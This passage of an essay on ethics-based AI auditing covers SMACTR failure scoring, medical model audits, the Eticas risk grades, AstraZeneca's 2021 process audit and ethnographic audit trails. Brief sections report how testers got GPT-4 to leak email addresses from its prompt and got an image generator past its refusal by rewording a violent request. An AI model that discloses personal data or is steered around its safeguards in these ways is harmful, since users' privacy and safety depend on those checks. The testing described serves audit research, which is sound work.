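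Multiplying the scores can also push a disastrous failure down the list. A failure that could kill somebody, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 4, gets 80, which is less than the booth got for a missed smile. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted SMACTR for hospitals in *The medical algorithmic audit*. They warn that the multiplied score does not measure safety and that auditors should not set a pass mark for it. They use it only to decide which risks need attention soonest.

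### When the audit may advise against building

The child-abuse screening tool goes through the same five stages, but its potential for serious harm is clear from the start. If the tool wrongly flags families, staff have more cases than they can handle, and a child may be taken from a family that could have recovered. If it misses a case, a child may die. The tool also uses data about minors, which threatens the privacy principle, and it may have learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. To check for this bias, the auditors would run the tool on varied profiles and change details that correlate with membership in a vulnerable group.

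Raji and colleagues use this kind of case to warn that metrics can hide value choices. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a year and 200 of them concern children in serious danger. The developers could set the tool to flag few reports or many:

| Setting | Children in danger found | Children in danger missed | Families wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
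| Strict | 120 | 80 | 180 | 97.4% |
| Loose | 180 | 20 | 1,320 | 86.6% |

The most accurate tool is one that never flags anyone. No other single measure would identify the best tool either, because someone has to decide how many wrongful investigations are acceptable to find 60 more children. Raji and colleagues think an organisation cannot decide this without stating its values. They want auditors to ask about it in the interviews, where engineers may reveal assumptions that are missing from the figures.

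For this project, the audit might recommend a delay or cancellation. The team would have to look further into whether anyone should build such a tool, and whether the team could make all the changes the audit called for. The audit can therefore question the project itself as well as find defects to repair. But the auditors only inform the decision, and Company X would lose a client's fee by following their advice.

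Raji and colleagues also don't specify how a company should choose which systems to audit. Company X could audit the photo booth in great detail without ever auditing the screening tool.

### Use on real systems

Google does not appear to have published a SMACTR audit of any of its own products, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework ever delayed or stopped a launch there. The clearest example of its use is in medicine.

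Researchers in Australia audited an AI model trained on more than 45,000 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital to find hip fractures in x-rays. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the model found 95.5% of fractures, against 94.5% for the best radiologist, and correctly cleared 99.5% of x-rays without a fracture. But the audit showed that it had missed an "extremely obvious" fracture and made a cluster of errors in patients with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and the study's lead author, said these risks "were only detected via audit".

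The auditors scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 and dropped the detection score. Liu and colleagues explain that hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly every line would have had the same detection score. Ordinary validation had also caught a substantial shift in the model's balance between missed fractures and false alarms on x-rays from a hospital in California.

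This is good evidence that a structured search can find dangerous faults in a system with excellent average performance before any patient depends on it. It is weaker evidence for ethics-based auditing in a company. The hip-fracture model was still in preclinical testing, so the auditors did not have to delay a commercial launch, and their baseline was patient safety rather than a set of corporate principles. Doctors also largely agree that missing an obvious fracture is a failure, but they would agree less about the right setting for the child-abuse tool.

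An audit of a product in daily use would test more of the argument. In *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) planned such an audit of DERM, a Skin Analytics tool that a Birmingham hospital trust was using to sort patients with suspected skin cancer. They intended to interview the people involved about whether the audit helped them find and report safety problems, but the paper is a protocol and contains no results.

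Researchers have also tried failure analysis on its own for AI outside medicine. In 2023, Rismani and colleagues studied AI models that generate images from text. Four of the six authors worked at Google, including Andrew Smart, who had co-written the SMACTR paper. In one analysis, they took the published steps Google had used to filter the training data for its image generator Parti and asked how each could fail. They listed 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. For instance, a filter meant to remove text in languages other than English might also remove new English words or words that only some social groups use. The generator might then fail to interpret prompts from artists in those groups.

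The researchers believed that this problem had not been widely discussed before. The lead author took 10 to 12 hours to analyse one part of the system, which seems like little time for a list of 22 failures. But it was a proof of concept, none of the researchers had long experience in safety engineering, and they did not report any changes to a filter as a result. Practitioners seem open to the method. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, had already interviewed 30 of them, found that companies' ways of managing ethical risks were disjointed and inconsistent, and concluded that failure analysis could give them structure. But these were first reactions to a proposal, and people often like a procedure less once they have to use it.

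### Inside access and the employer's interest

Raji and colleagues make two main arguments for internal audits. Outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs, while insiders can examine the training data and earlier versions and can talk to the engineers. Outside auditors also tend to begin work after launch, when the system may already have hurt people.

The argument from access is weaker when applied to testing. Liu and colleagues think an auditor who can run a medical model on new cases gets most of the benefit of seeing its code. They give access to the full training data a low priority because a model's errors on those data poorly predict its errors in use. Rismani and colleagues found 22 failures without detailed information about the model.

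Access matters more for finding out how people made decisions. Rismani and colleagues also used a related method that maps who gives instructions to whom, and found another way the process could fail, which is that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Companies generally keep such information confidential. In *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the researchers had part of the social network's code but could not question its engineers or see undisclosed settings. They could only list the points where they were unable to investigate further, while an internal auditor would have had documents.

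The better argument for an internal audit is that it can happen before launch. If an insider finds that the photo booth fails to respond to some customers, the company can retrain the model before anyone pays for a picture. An outsider who finds the problem after launch can embarrass the company, but customers will already have used the booth.

Raji and colleagues admit, however, that internal auditors share the interests of the company they audit, and that it is hard for them to stay objective. They advise auditors to be aware of their own and the company's biases, so that audits do not become "acts of reputation management". They also want auditors to follow a fixed, openly described procedure, and cite surveys on tax auditing which found that a vetted method helped persuade companies to accept the results. They regard internal audits as only one part of a larger system of checks, and hope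 that outside auditors will be able to use the documents.

None of this protects an auditor whose manager dislikes a finding. The framework does not specify whom the auditors report to, who may overrule them or what the company must publish. It gives auditors the same access as a financial auditor but does not settle the questions of independence that people in finance have argued over for decades.

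Just over a year after the paper appeared, two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left Google in disputes with the company. They had jointly led its Ethical AI team and were the lead authors of the papers that introduced datasheets and model cards. In late 2020, managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru replied with conditions for staying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google could not meet them. Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, told staff in an email he later made public that the paper ignored relevant research, that its authors had not left enough time for internal review, and that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her.

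Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Axios had reported in January that Mitchell was using scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity at Google and about how it had fired Gebru.

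By either side's account of the two disputes, Google alone decided whether its ethics researchers could publish under its name and whether they kept their jobs. An internal auditor who recommends cancelling a profitable product depends on the employer in the same way. Neither dispute was about a SMACTR audit, so they do not show that Google ignored one.

### Newer failures, thresholds and tests

Engineers have since extended failure analysis to kinds of AI that Raji and colleagues did not discuss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks. It adds failures in planning and in communication between agents, as well as organisational causes such as unclear rules about whom to alert. *The ML FMEA in Action*, from the engineering association SAE International, applies the method to self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots.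 Its new "Step Zero", in which engineers define the problem and look for hazards in the whole system, resembles SMACTR's scoping stage.

Raji and colleagues left for later the harder problem of deciding how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups. They hoped that people working on ethics would develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, now has its own thresholds. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) sorts AI risks into 70 types, based on the company's work with more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. At least 74 such taxonomies already existed, but the Eticas team argues that almost all of them name risks without explaining how to test for them.

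The team follows one risk, the leaking of personal information, from naming it to grading it. It uses published test results for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023. The testers put email addresses in the model's prompt and then tried to get it to reveal them. The model never did so when the prompt contained no examples of a model disclosing such information, but it revealed the addresses in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. On Eticas's scale from 0 to 5, these results have severities of 1, 4 and 5. The worst result sets the grade, which is E, the lowest. An auditor who reported only the average leak rate, 45%, would hide how sharply the rate rose after a single example.

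The company applies a stricter threshold to information that a model has memorised from its training data, with the top severity starting at a leak rate of 30%, compared with 60% for information that a user has typed in. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that the user at least has some idea that the typed information is there. One can disagree with this value judgement, but the auditors have written it down with a number attached, which makes it more explicit than most companies' AI principles.

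Eticas's baseline is also harder for a client to manipulate than the one in SMACTR. The auditor brings the list of risks and has matched it to 18 outside frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, so the client cannot choose only principles that its product already satisfies. But the auditing firm, rather than the client, now sets the thresholds, and it publishes them only for worked examples and keeps the rest proprietary. Someone who reads that a hiring tool earned a B for fairness may have no way to find out what result would have earned a C. Eticas describes the published thresholds as a first attempt, and has run the whole process, from test to grade, in only two of its five core areas.

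Far more measures exist for fairness than for avoiding harm. In *Ethics Testing*, Tan, Wang and Li (2026) want to fill part of that gap for AI that generates text, code, images or video. They start with a harmless request, insert something harmful by a fixed rule, and check whether the system refuses or gives a warning. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer could produce many such tests, which would suit SMACTR's testing stage.

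Their five small case studies found inconsistent behaviour. Microsoft's image generator objected to a request for a picture of a father hitting a boy violently, but drew one when asked to show the father hitting a ball and then the boy. ChatGPT 3.5 used a violent phrase as a function name without comment, but gave a warning when the program was to print the same phrase. The researchers tried only a few requests on tools that are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that an auditor who tries only one wording can easily pass a system that would fail with another.

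Tan and colleagues acknowledge that testers lack a reliable way to judge whether an answer is acceptable, and their own examples illustrate the problem. In one, they asked ChatGPT to write a software requirement that "displays child abuse", and counted it as a failure when a reworded version of the request brought no warning. But the wording is ambiguous, and an engineer at Company X working on the screening tool might have a good reason to ask for something very similar.

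## AstraZeneca's audit of 2021

In the last quarter of 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca had an outside firm audit its use of AI against its own ethical principles. Two Oxford researchers, Mökander and Floridi, spent a year watching the company prepare for the audit and go through it. Their paper, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), is one of the few detailed accounts of an ethics-based audit inside a large company.

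AstraZeneca had about 76,000 employees and annual revenue of $26 billion. It used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity. It also trained AI systems to spot patterns in patients' responses that might show a drug was unsafe. A fault in such a system could hurt patients, but adding more checks could also hurt them by delaying the approval of a good system.

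### From principles to an outside audit

In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published five Principles for Ethical Data and AI. Under these principles, the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial. Staff had spent more than six months drafting them, consulting executives, developers and outside experts.

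The company had commercial as well as ethical reasons for doing this. Mökander and Floridi write that publishing the principles strengthened its brand, and that the procedures for following them would help it prepare for new laws. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Why healthcare providers need a policy on AI ethics*, called AstraZeneca a leader in the sector and cited the principles.

AstraZeneca's divisions operate largely independently, so each could govern AI in its own way as long as its approach matched the principles. The company supported them with four projects. It wrote a compliance document breaking each principle into more specific statements. Its research data office built a "Responsible AI Playbook", an online collection of guidance on developing, testing and using AI, with summaries of the relevant regulations. It created an "AI resolution board" to review high-risk uses and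 an internal consultancy to advise project teams and monitor how they governed their AI. Finally, it commissioned the audit.

### Two statements about fairness

The compliance document turned the word "fair" into two statements. One is "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets in our Data & AI systems". An auditor can look for evidence that a team did this by asking where it got its data, which groups of patients are missing and what it did about the gaps. AstraZeneca's auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data. But a team that tried to find better data and failed would still keep the promise, because it only has to "endeavour".

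In the other statement, the company says it treats people and communities "fairly and equitably" in the design, process and outcome distribution of its AI systems. An auditor can see from this where to look, but the statement doesn't define fairness beyond those words. The invented bank's lending team chose a measure, statistical parity, and a limit of five percentage points. AstraZeneca's statement includes neither, so a project team would have to choose both before a test could show the statement to be false.

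Both statements are easier to check than the word "fair". An auditor could check the one about data mainly from records and interviews, but checking whether outcomes are equitable requires examining the outcomes themselves.

### What the auditors examined

A confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from naming the auditor, which they describe only as a leading professional services firm. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI overall, then looked in depth at selected projects that developed or used it. In both parts they interviewed decision-makers and read a sample of documents. They did not review source code or datasets, or test any system's outputs.

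It was therefore purely a process audit. The auditors assessed whether AstraZeneca's procedures were sound and complete, and how far different parts of the company followed them.

The researchers call the auditor an independent third party, which fits the usual definition. But AstraZeneca hired the firm, people within the company chose the projects for detailed review, and the intended readers were the company's decision-makers. An outside firm may notice faults that insiders overlook, but these arrangements gave it little independence in setting the scope or publishing the results. The paper does not include the auditors' findings on any individual project.

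### The study and its funding

Mökander and Floridi followed the company from the publication of its principles to the end of the audit. They read working documents and joined weekly meetings, all held online because of the pandemic. In some meetings, employees prepared for the audit or discussed its results, and in others the auditors questioned employees. The researchers also interviewed 18 people, some more than once, for one to two hours at a time. They found some interviewees through earlier ones and tried to include people in different roles. To put people at ease, they took notes instead of recording, so the quotations in the paper depend on those notes.

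AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship that the university administered and paid out. This connection also helped him get access to the company. In his thesis, Mökander explains that AstraZeneca already trusted his institute and had an interest in being associated with research on responsible AI. He had considered studying a German car company, but it planned to audit itself, and he had no comparable relationship with it.

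Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to produce results their sponsor wants. They say they made their independence clear to everyone involved. AstraZeneca employees commented on earlier versions of the paper.

It was hard for Mökander to remain only an observer, because managers and developers asked him what the audit should cover and which measures to use. He says he directed them to sources without giving his own opinion. A follow-up article by Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance*, had three AstraZeneca employees among its five authors. It describes the whole team as having "helped guide and coordinate the roll-out" of AI governance at the company. But a footnote to the preprint gives that role to the employees and describes the two Oxford researchers as observers.

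The study's favourable conclusions call for more caution than the problems it reports, because a sponsored researcher has little to gain by inventing an employee's doubts about the point of the audit.

### Deciding what counted as AI

AstraZeneca had to decide which systems the principles covered before anyone could apply them. Internal audit staff worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. One manager told the researchers, "We are not doing any AI projects," explaining that the team used standard statistical techniques for large-scale analysis. The follow-up article describes "countless meetings" on the subject.

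AstraZeneca stopped looking for a precise definition of AI and listed the capabilities that would bring a system within its AI rules, with examples. The rules apply to a team that uses an automated statistical test to assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not to a researcher who runs a t-test, a standard check on whether the difference between two averages is likely to be due to chance. The two might use similar mathematics, but the automated test affects what happens to patients.

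Systems covered by the rules then received a low, medium or high risk rating, based on the harm they could do to people or the company and how much they decided without human judgement. Systems with higher ratings had to meet stricter requirements.

This was a sensible compromise. A list of examples is easy to use, and it focuses attention on consequences rather than on whether software counts as AI. But someone has to judge the cases that aren't on the list, and managers who are sure they don't work with AI may never look at it. Mökander and Floridi conclude that auditors will struggle to verify claims about a company's AI until people throughout the company accept what the rules cover.

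### Projects chosen by the business

Even with the list of examples, AstraZeneca had no inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on people in the business to identify and select projects for detailed review.

The study gives no sign that anyone hid a bad project, but the selection could have been skewed anyway, because a manager asked to suggest a project will naturally think of one with a cooperative team and tidy records. Suppose a company has 200 AI systems, 20 of them badly documented, and the auditors have time to review ten. If they choose at random, they have about a two in three chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. If managers choose ten they know are well documented, the chance is zero. The auditors could write an accurate report on the ten systems in either case, but they could draw conclusions about the other 190 only from the random sample.

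The framework by Raji and colleagues at Google has the same gap. AstraZeneca could at least have asked its auditors to report how the business made the selection.

### Different ideas of risk

The research division builds many of its own AI systems and has a central office to manage its data. Many of the division's employees work with patients or their data, so they tended to think of risks to patients. One interviewee said that colleagues with long experience of data protection heard "AI ethics" and immediately thought of privacy breaches. In the commercial division, sales staff mostly used analytics software, and data management was less centralised. People there usually understood risk in financial or contractual terms.

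Both kinds of risk are real, but they are hard to rate on a single scale. A forecasting tool that sends sales staff to some hospitals more than others might look low-risk to someone thinking about contracts, but riskier to someone thinking about which patients would be last to hear about a new treatment. The rating determines how closely the company examines the tool.

In their paper, Mökander and Floridi suggest checking legal and regulatory compliance with the same procedures everywhere, but adapting more open-ended risk reviews to each division. The follow-up article expresses less confidence in uniform compliance checks, because regulations differ between countries and industries. It recommends reviewing risk in every division while leaving managers room to justify their own arrangements. That would suit a decentralised company, but it would make it harder for an auditor to compare how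 well divisions do.

During the audit, a year after the board published the principles, some employees in parts of the company still did not know the compliance document existed.

### Data that suppliers kept to themselves

AstraZeneca bought some of its AI systems and developed others with partners. The compliance document called for inclusive datasets, but the auditors could properly examine whether datasets were inclusive only for systems the company had trained itself. For bought systems, neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca's staff could fully see the data or how the supplier had used it. When asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied, "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success."

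If only in-house systems have to meet the principles, a manager can avoid them by giving a risky project to a contractor. Floridi calls this "ethics dumping". He and Mökander recommend making the principles a condition of purchasing contracts and research partnerships. Large buyers like AstraZeneca have some power to insist on this, although a supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret.

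AstraZeneca had not solved the problem by the following summer. The trade site Dataconomy (2022) quoted Alimi, from the company's data office, as saying "I wouldn't say we are there yet" on whether purchased systems and research partners met the principles and how to demonstrate this.

### What changed and what nobody measured

The best evidence for the audit is that it prompted changes in the months before it began. Because managers knew that auditors were coming, they talked to their teams about the principles, and divisions developed procedures to show that they were following them. Mökander and Floridi describe the audit as a catalyst for change inside the company.

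Critics of auditing could use the same evidence. Michael Power argues that organisations change in order to become auditable, and some employees at AstraZeneca noticed the danger. One worried about how much attention the preparations took, and felt a need to remind colleagues that the purpose was "to do the right thing", not to satisfy the auditors. The study ended too soon to show whether the new procedures became part of everyday work or lapsed once the auditors left.

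The auditors' methods seem to have helped. They asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair or robust, instead of working through a list of yes/no questions, so developers had to explain how and why they had built a system as they did. The researchers thought the most useful moments came when AstraZeneca's experts and the auditors argued about how to measure a model's properties. One auditor said the richest information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions". Raji and colleagues had recommended open questions for the same reason, and the AstraZeneca audit supports their recommendation, though nobody directly compared open questions with yes/no ones.

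Some employees were not convinced. "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" said one, who complained that the auditors talked only about basic assumptions and whether the documentation was complete. The paper's interviewee numbers show that this was the same person who had been unable to get a partner's training data. The auditors' interest in documentation was relevant to AI, because a question about it had revealed that the company was working with an AI system whose training data its own staff could not inspect. The paper does not say whether AstraZeneca then obtained the data, stopped using the system or carried on as before.

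Supporters expect an audit to change some decisions about AI systems. Mökander and Floridi report changes in procedures and in what people discussed, but they don't report any system that the company delayed, altered or withdrew because of the audit. One employee said that working with the company's AI ethics team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways", but this is praise for advice from colleagues, which a company can provide without hiring an auditor.

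The researchers could have missed such a decision or been unable to publish it. They aimed to describe the difficulties of carrying out an audit and chose not to measure its effects on AI systems. Their study therefore shows that a large company can complete an ethics-based audit and that preparing for one can prompt people to act, but it provides no evidence that AstraZeneca's AI became fairer or safer.

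### Claims that a process audit can verify

Mökander and Floridi defend leaving out technical tests. A process audit requires less access to confidential code and data, so companies are more likely to agree to it. It can also improve the procedures that shape future systems, whereas a test applies to the system as it is now. But they accept that an audit without technical elements cannot verify claims about the effects self-learning systems may have over time. It can instead verify whether a company has adequate procedures for managing quality.

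Applied to AstraZeneca, that would mean roughly the following:

| Claim | Could this audit verify it? |
|---|---|
| The company has a procedure for rating AI systems by risk | Yes, the auditors could read it |
| The team on a reviewed project followed the procedure | Largely, if its records and answers were honest |
| Every AI project in the company follows the procedure | No, because there was no inventory or random sample |
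| A system built in-house uses inclusive data | Only as far as the team had documented the data |
| A supplier's system uses inclusive data | No, unless the supplier opened its records |
| A system produces equitable outcomes for patients | No, this requires examining its outputs |
| A system will remain safe as conditions change | No, this requires monitoring it in use |

The difference matters in medicine. Researchers have found racial bias in the readings of pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen levels in a patient's blood. A good process auditor might have asked whether the manufacturer had compared a device's accuracy across racial groups. If it had not, the auditor could report the omission but would not know whether the device was biased.

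Even the claims about procedure depend heavily on what people say and write down, and critics object that such audits miss much of daily practice. AstraZeneca could fairly have announced that an outside firm had reviewed how it governs AI, but announcing that the firm had found its AI fair would have been audit-washing.

### The cost

The audit took 14 weeks. According to the follow-up article, AstraZeneca's employees spent around 2,000 hours on it, equivalent to between three and four people working full time throughout. AstraZeneca also paid the auditor a fee, which neither paper gives. Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch" because it involved no technical tests.

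Preparing the company to be audited took much more work than the audit. About four full-time staff coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. If each worked 1,700 hours a year, that comes to 13,600 hours, nearly seven times the hours spent on the audit. This excludes the time of everyone they consulted.

Spending 2,000 hours on an audit is a small expense for a company of AstraZeneca's size, but at a start-up with 20 employees it would take up more than a year of one person's work. An audit of a single product should take less. Mökander and Floridi argue that companies have a financial reason to pay for audits, because fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it at the design stage. But they don't report any fault that AstraZeneca's auditors caught early, so they show no saving to weigh against the hours.

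### AstraZeneca since the audit

AstraZeneca still governs AI through its divisions. Brian Dummann, the company's chief data officer, said in CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025) that no central group decides which projects to pursue. A central data office sets standards and provides guidance, and AI governance comes under the company's wider rules for managing data. Dummann called the process for governing AI risk the newest part of those rules, and said the company was "still evolving how we manage risk and approvals".

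The business school IMD reports that AstraZeneca also has a company-wide training programme with a qualification in generative AI. An undated job advert, WORK180's *Senior Director, AI Governance*, describes a role overseeing AI governance assessments in the company's research division.

The company has kept working on the subject, and some of the structures from 2021 seem to have lasted in some form. But internal assessments are first-party work, and Dummann did not mention a second outside audit in the interview. One of the Oxford group's seven criteria was that auditing should be continuous, and the 2021 audit could not cover the generative systems that the company's employees now train to use.

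### How typical the audit was

Mökander and Floridi consider AstraZeneca highly representative of large companies that have adopted principles for AI, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and BMW. Asking people who audit many companies is a better way to judge how representative it is. In *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people who carried out or coordinated such audits. The interviewees worked for 23 organisations in seven countries, 18 of which audited other companies. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, months after AstraZeneca's audit.

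AstraZeneca had chosen a governance audit, a common type that examines a company's processes and structures. Ten of the 23 organisations worked only on governance audits. Five concentrated on algorithmic audits, which examine the data, performance and results of particular systems, and four did both. The other four sold software for tasks such as measuring bias. Audits could last from a few weeks to a year or more, so AstraZeneca's 14 weeks was not unusual.

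The auditors described many of the same difficulties. One of them said, "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits." Clients often had no inventory of their models and could not say which data a model used or who had made the main decisions about it. Departments had competing priorities, and some did not talk to one another. Auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to create basic records.

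Before the auditors arrived, AstraZeneca had a compliance document, a playbook and staff working on AI governance. If a company this well prepared could not list its AI systems, less organised ones probably couldn't either.

Reporting was weak across the field. Auditors wrote a technical report in almost every audit, but nearly always for the client's own use. One auditor suggested that a client could edit an internal report into a public version for its website, or as a "sweetener for regulators". A company may have good reasons to remove confidential details, but editing its own audit report also lets it remove negative findings.

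Very few of the auditors had clear criteria for a successful audit, and several were surprised to be asked about them. Some counted a finished report as a success, while others wanted to see the client act on their recommendations. They mostly talked to technical staff, managers and specialists in risk or law, and only occasionally to members of the public. The AstraZeneca paper mentions no patients among the people questioned in the company's audit.

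Schiff and colleagues heard about changes to AI systems, whereas the AstraZeneca study reports none. One auditor described removing 20 features from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced the difference in how it affected different groups. Another said that clients had stopped using several of the systems the auditor's organisation had examined, but did not say whether the audits were the reason. These are auditors' accounts of their own work, and nobody checked them against the clients' records. Still, the first auditor could point to a measured improvement because someone had tested the model.

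Many interviewees doubted that their work counted as "true" auditing. External auditors often combined audits with consulting and hoped that clients would hire them again. Schiff and colleagues conclude that most external work did not yet meet the usual standards of independence and open reporting. They think it is too early to call this a failure, because auditors were developing methods that a more mature field could use.

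The study gives a limited picture of the field. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and only 34 of the 100 people they approached took part. Nearly all the work concerned private companies. The interviews took place before the EU adopted its AI Act, which the auditors mentioned more than any other regulation. Most expected new laws to be companies' main reason for commissioning audits, and one thought companies would "not feel the heat for several years".

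## Recording decisions as they are made: an ethnographic audit trail

AstraZeneca's auditors worked from interviews and documents, so they could learn only what people remembered or had written down. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, Yung-Hsuan Wu (2024) argues that ethics-based auditors usually have this problem, and proposes that an observer sit in the lab and take notes while developers make their choices.

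Wu criticizes existing audits for starting from a preset list of principles, because auditors may miss anything the list doesn't cover, including new risks. Wu also objects that auditors arrive after the developers have built the system, too late to see which other designs they considered and why they dropped them. Technical reports don't help much, because they tend to be "purified accounts" that describe the steps that worked and leave out the ones that didn't.

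The complaint about timing is too sweeping, because Raji and colleagues designed their framework for use during development, with interviews as part of one stage. But an engineer in an interview still describes a choice from memory, even if the team made it only last month.

### Three episodes from a lab in Belgrade

From October to December 2023, Wu observed the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports small and developing states in diplomacy. He made two trips to Belgrade, where the lab is, and joined other meetings online. He recorded meetings with people's consent, looked at code and held interviews to check his interpretations. The lab was building a system to report on diplomatic conferences. The system transcribed session recordings, summarised the transcripts in several formats and, in some versions, let users ask a chatbot questions.

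The foundation's director had wanted something like this for decades. In 1992 he wrote a master's thesis on an AI system for assigning legal responsibility after international environmental accidents, and he later wrote about managing knowledge in diplomacy. He told the lab to automate the whole reporting workflow, not to build a separate tool for transcripts or summaries. The developers therefore had to describe reporting as a series of steps a machine could repeat. A human reporter might also look things up, consult a colleague or email a panellist to ask what a remark meant, but none of this fitted the series. In effect, the foundation had put speed and volume ahead of checking what speakers meant, though nobody seems to have described it that way.

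An auditor who came later could test whether the summaries matched the transcripts, but might never think to ask about emails that nobody sends any more. Still, this episode gives Wu's argument little support. The lab began its experiments in 2020, so he wasn't there when the director set the task. He must have reconstructed the history from the director's writing and what people told him, and a patient interviewer could have done the same.

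The lab also had to decide what a good summary contains. A linguist taught the developers to see a session as questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide each answer into key points and supporting facts. The developers instructed the system accordingly. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the Internet Governance Forum for years, instead wanted whatever speakers said this year that they had not said before. The lab began working on that too. Wu drew flowcharts of a typical panel discussion, based on the handful of conferences he had attended, and wrote a script telling a model to extract information that fit them.

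Novelty is a useful standard for an expert, but not a neutral one. A report on what is new would give little space to a small country that raises the same unmet demand every year, and the foundation exists to help such countries. An auditor who interviewed the developers afterwards would probably hear that key points and supporting facts were the obvious format, and would have no reason to ask for the debater.

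The last episode concerns the chatbot, which searched the transcripts for passages close in meaning to the user's question and wrote an answer from them. The lab's manager worried that the passages lost their context. He gave the example of Donald Trump calling for a wall on the southern US border. If Trump was president at the time, this is probably the official US position. Otherwise it is his personal opinion, and the search could not distinguish the two cases. A diplomat who relied on the answer might misreport a government's policy. The chatbot already had a button that showed the source passages, and in December the lab began testing other ways to search.

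The manager called this a performance problem. If an auditor had later asked what ethical issues the team had discussed, the manager might well have answered "none". Wu noticed the issue because he was there when the manager kept bringing it up, and this is the best evidence for his proposal. He draws a much broader conclusion from it, that every design decision is both technical and ethical. If that is true, an observer can't decide which decisions to record by asking which ones are ethical.

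None of these episodes shows the lab choosing between two designs, although missing alternatives are central to Wu's complaint. The chatbot episode comes closest, but the experiments were still running when he wrote.

### What the observer would write down

Ethnographers study a group by spending time among its members. In an ethnographic audit trail, a social scientist, ethicist or anthropologist would join the lab and keep a dated record as the developers build a model. Software such as GitHub already lists every change to the code. For the important changes, the observer would record whom the developers consulted, which options they argued over, what they tried without success and who had the power to decide. Wu does not supply a template for an entry.

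An auditor would use the trail as evidence in an ordinary ethics-based audit. If the foundation claimed that its summaries were impartial, for example, the auditor could look up how the lab had decided what to summarise. The trail might also reveal a risk that none of the principles covers, in which case the organisation could add a new principle. Wu also hopes that observers who regularly present their findings to the lab will get developers into the habit of discussing ethics.

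Wu admits that nobody has yet tested the method and that an observer cannot keep up with every change as software can. The observer therefore needs enough technical experience to judge which changes matter. Labs may also refuse to let an outsider in. Wu could write a little code, and he found that the more useful he was, the more the lab let him see. He calls this a "skill-to-access ratio".

### One decision, recorded in February and in April

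Suppose that the invented bank's lending team has to decide how to treat applicants who have recently moved from abroad and whose credit history is in another country. The system can count their history as zero, or the bank can pass their applications to loan officers, who are able to read foreign records. An observer in the room makes these notes:

> On 6 February, an analyst wants to send such applications to loan officers. There are about 40 a week, and each takes half an hour. The branch manager has nobody to do 20 hours of extra work before the launch. The team leader decides to count foreign history as zero "for now", and nobody takes responsibility for revisiting the decision. On 8 February, a test shows almost no effect on overall accuracy.

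In April, the team writes its own entry for the auditors:

> The system uses domestic credit history only. The team considered foreign records, but they come in many formats, and a test showed no material effect on accuracy.

Everything in the April entry is true, but an auditor who had only that entry would think the team made a technical decision based on a test. The team had actually decided two days before the test, because it was short of staff. The auditor also wouldn't learn that the arrangement was supposed to be temporary. With the February notes, the auditor could ask whether 20 hours a week was too much for a bank, and who should have reopened the question.

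The April entry has some advantages. Its writers know how things turned out, and an auditor can read it in seconds. The observer could also be mistaken, for instance if the team leader and the branch manager had settled the matter privately the day before the meeting.

The two records differ in author as well as date. A developer could have written a note on 6 February for a fraction of what an ethnographer costs, and it would probably have mentioned the staff shortage. The team would have been less likely to record that it hadn't assigned the follow-up to anyone. Minutes are another cheap source. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists unredacted records of board and committee discussions among the evidence internal auditors should see, but a lending team's weekly meeting may not have any minutes.

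### What an observer costs and changes

In a year, a full-time observer in one lab would work almost as many hours as AstraZeneca's employees spent on the company's whole audit. Wu concedes that his method takes more resources than others and is harder to scale. He recommends it where AI development is new, fast-moving or high-stakes, as in healthcare and legal systems. Even there, a company would have to choose which teams to observe, and it could choose the ones with the fewest problems to find.

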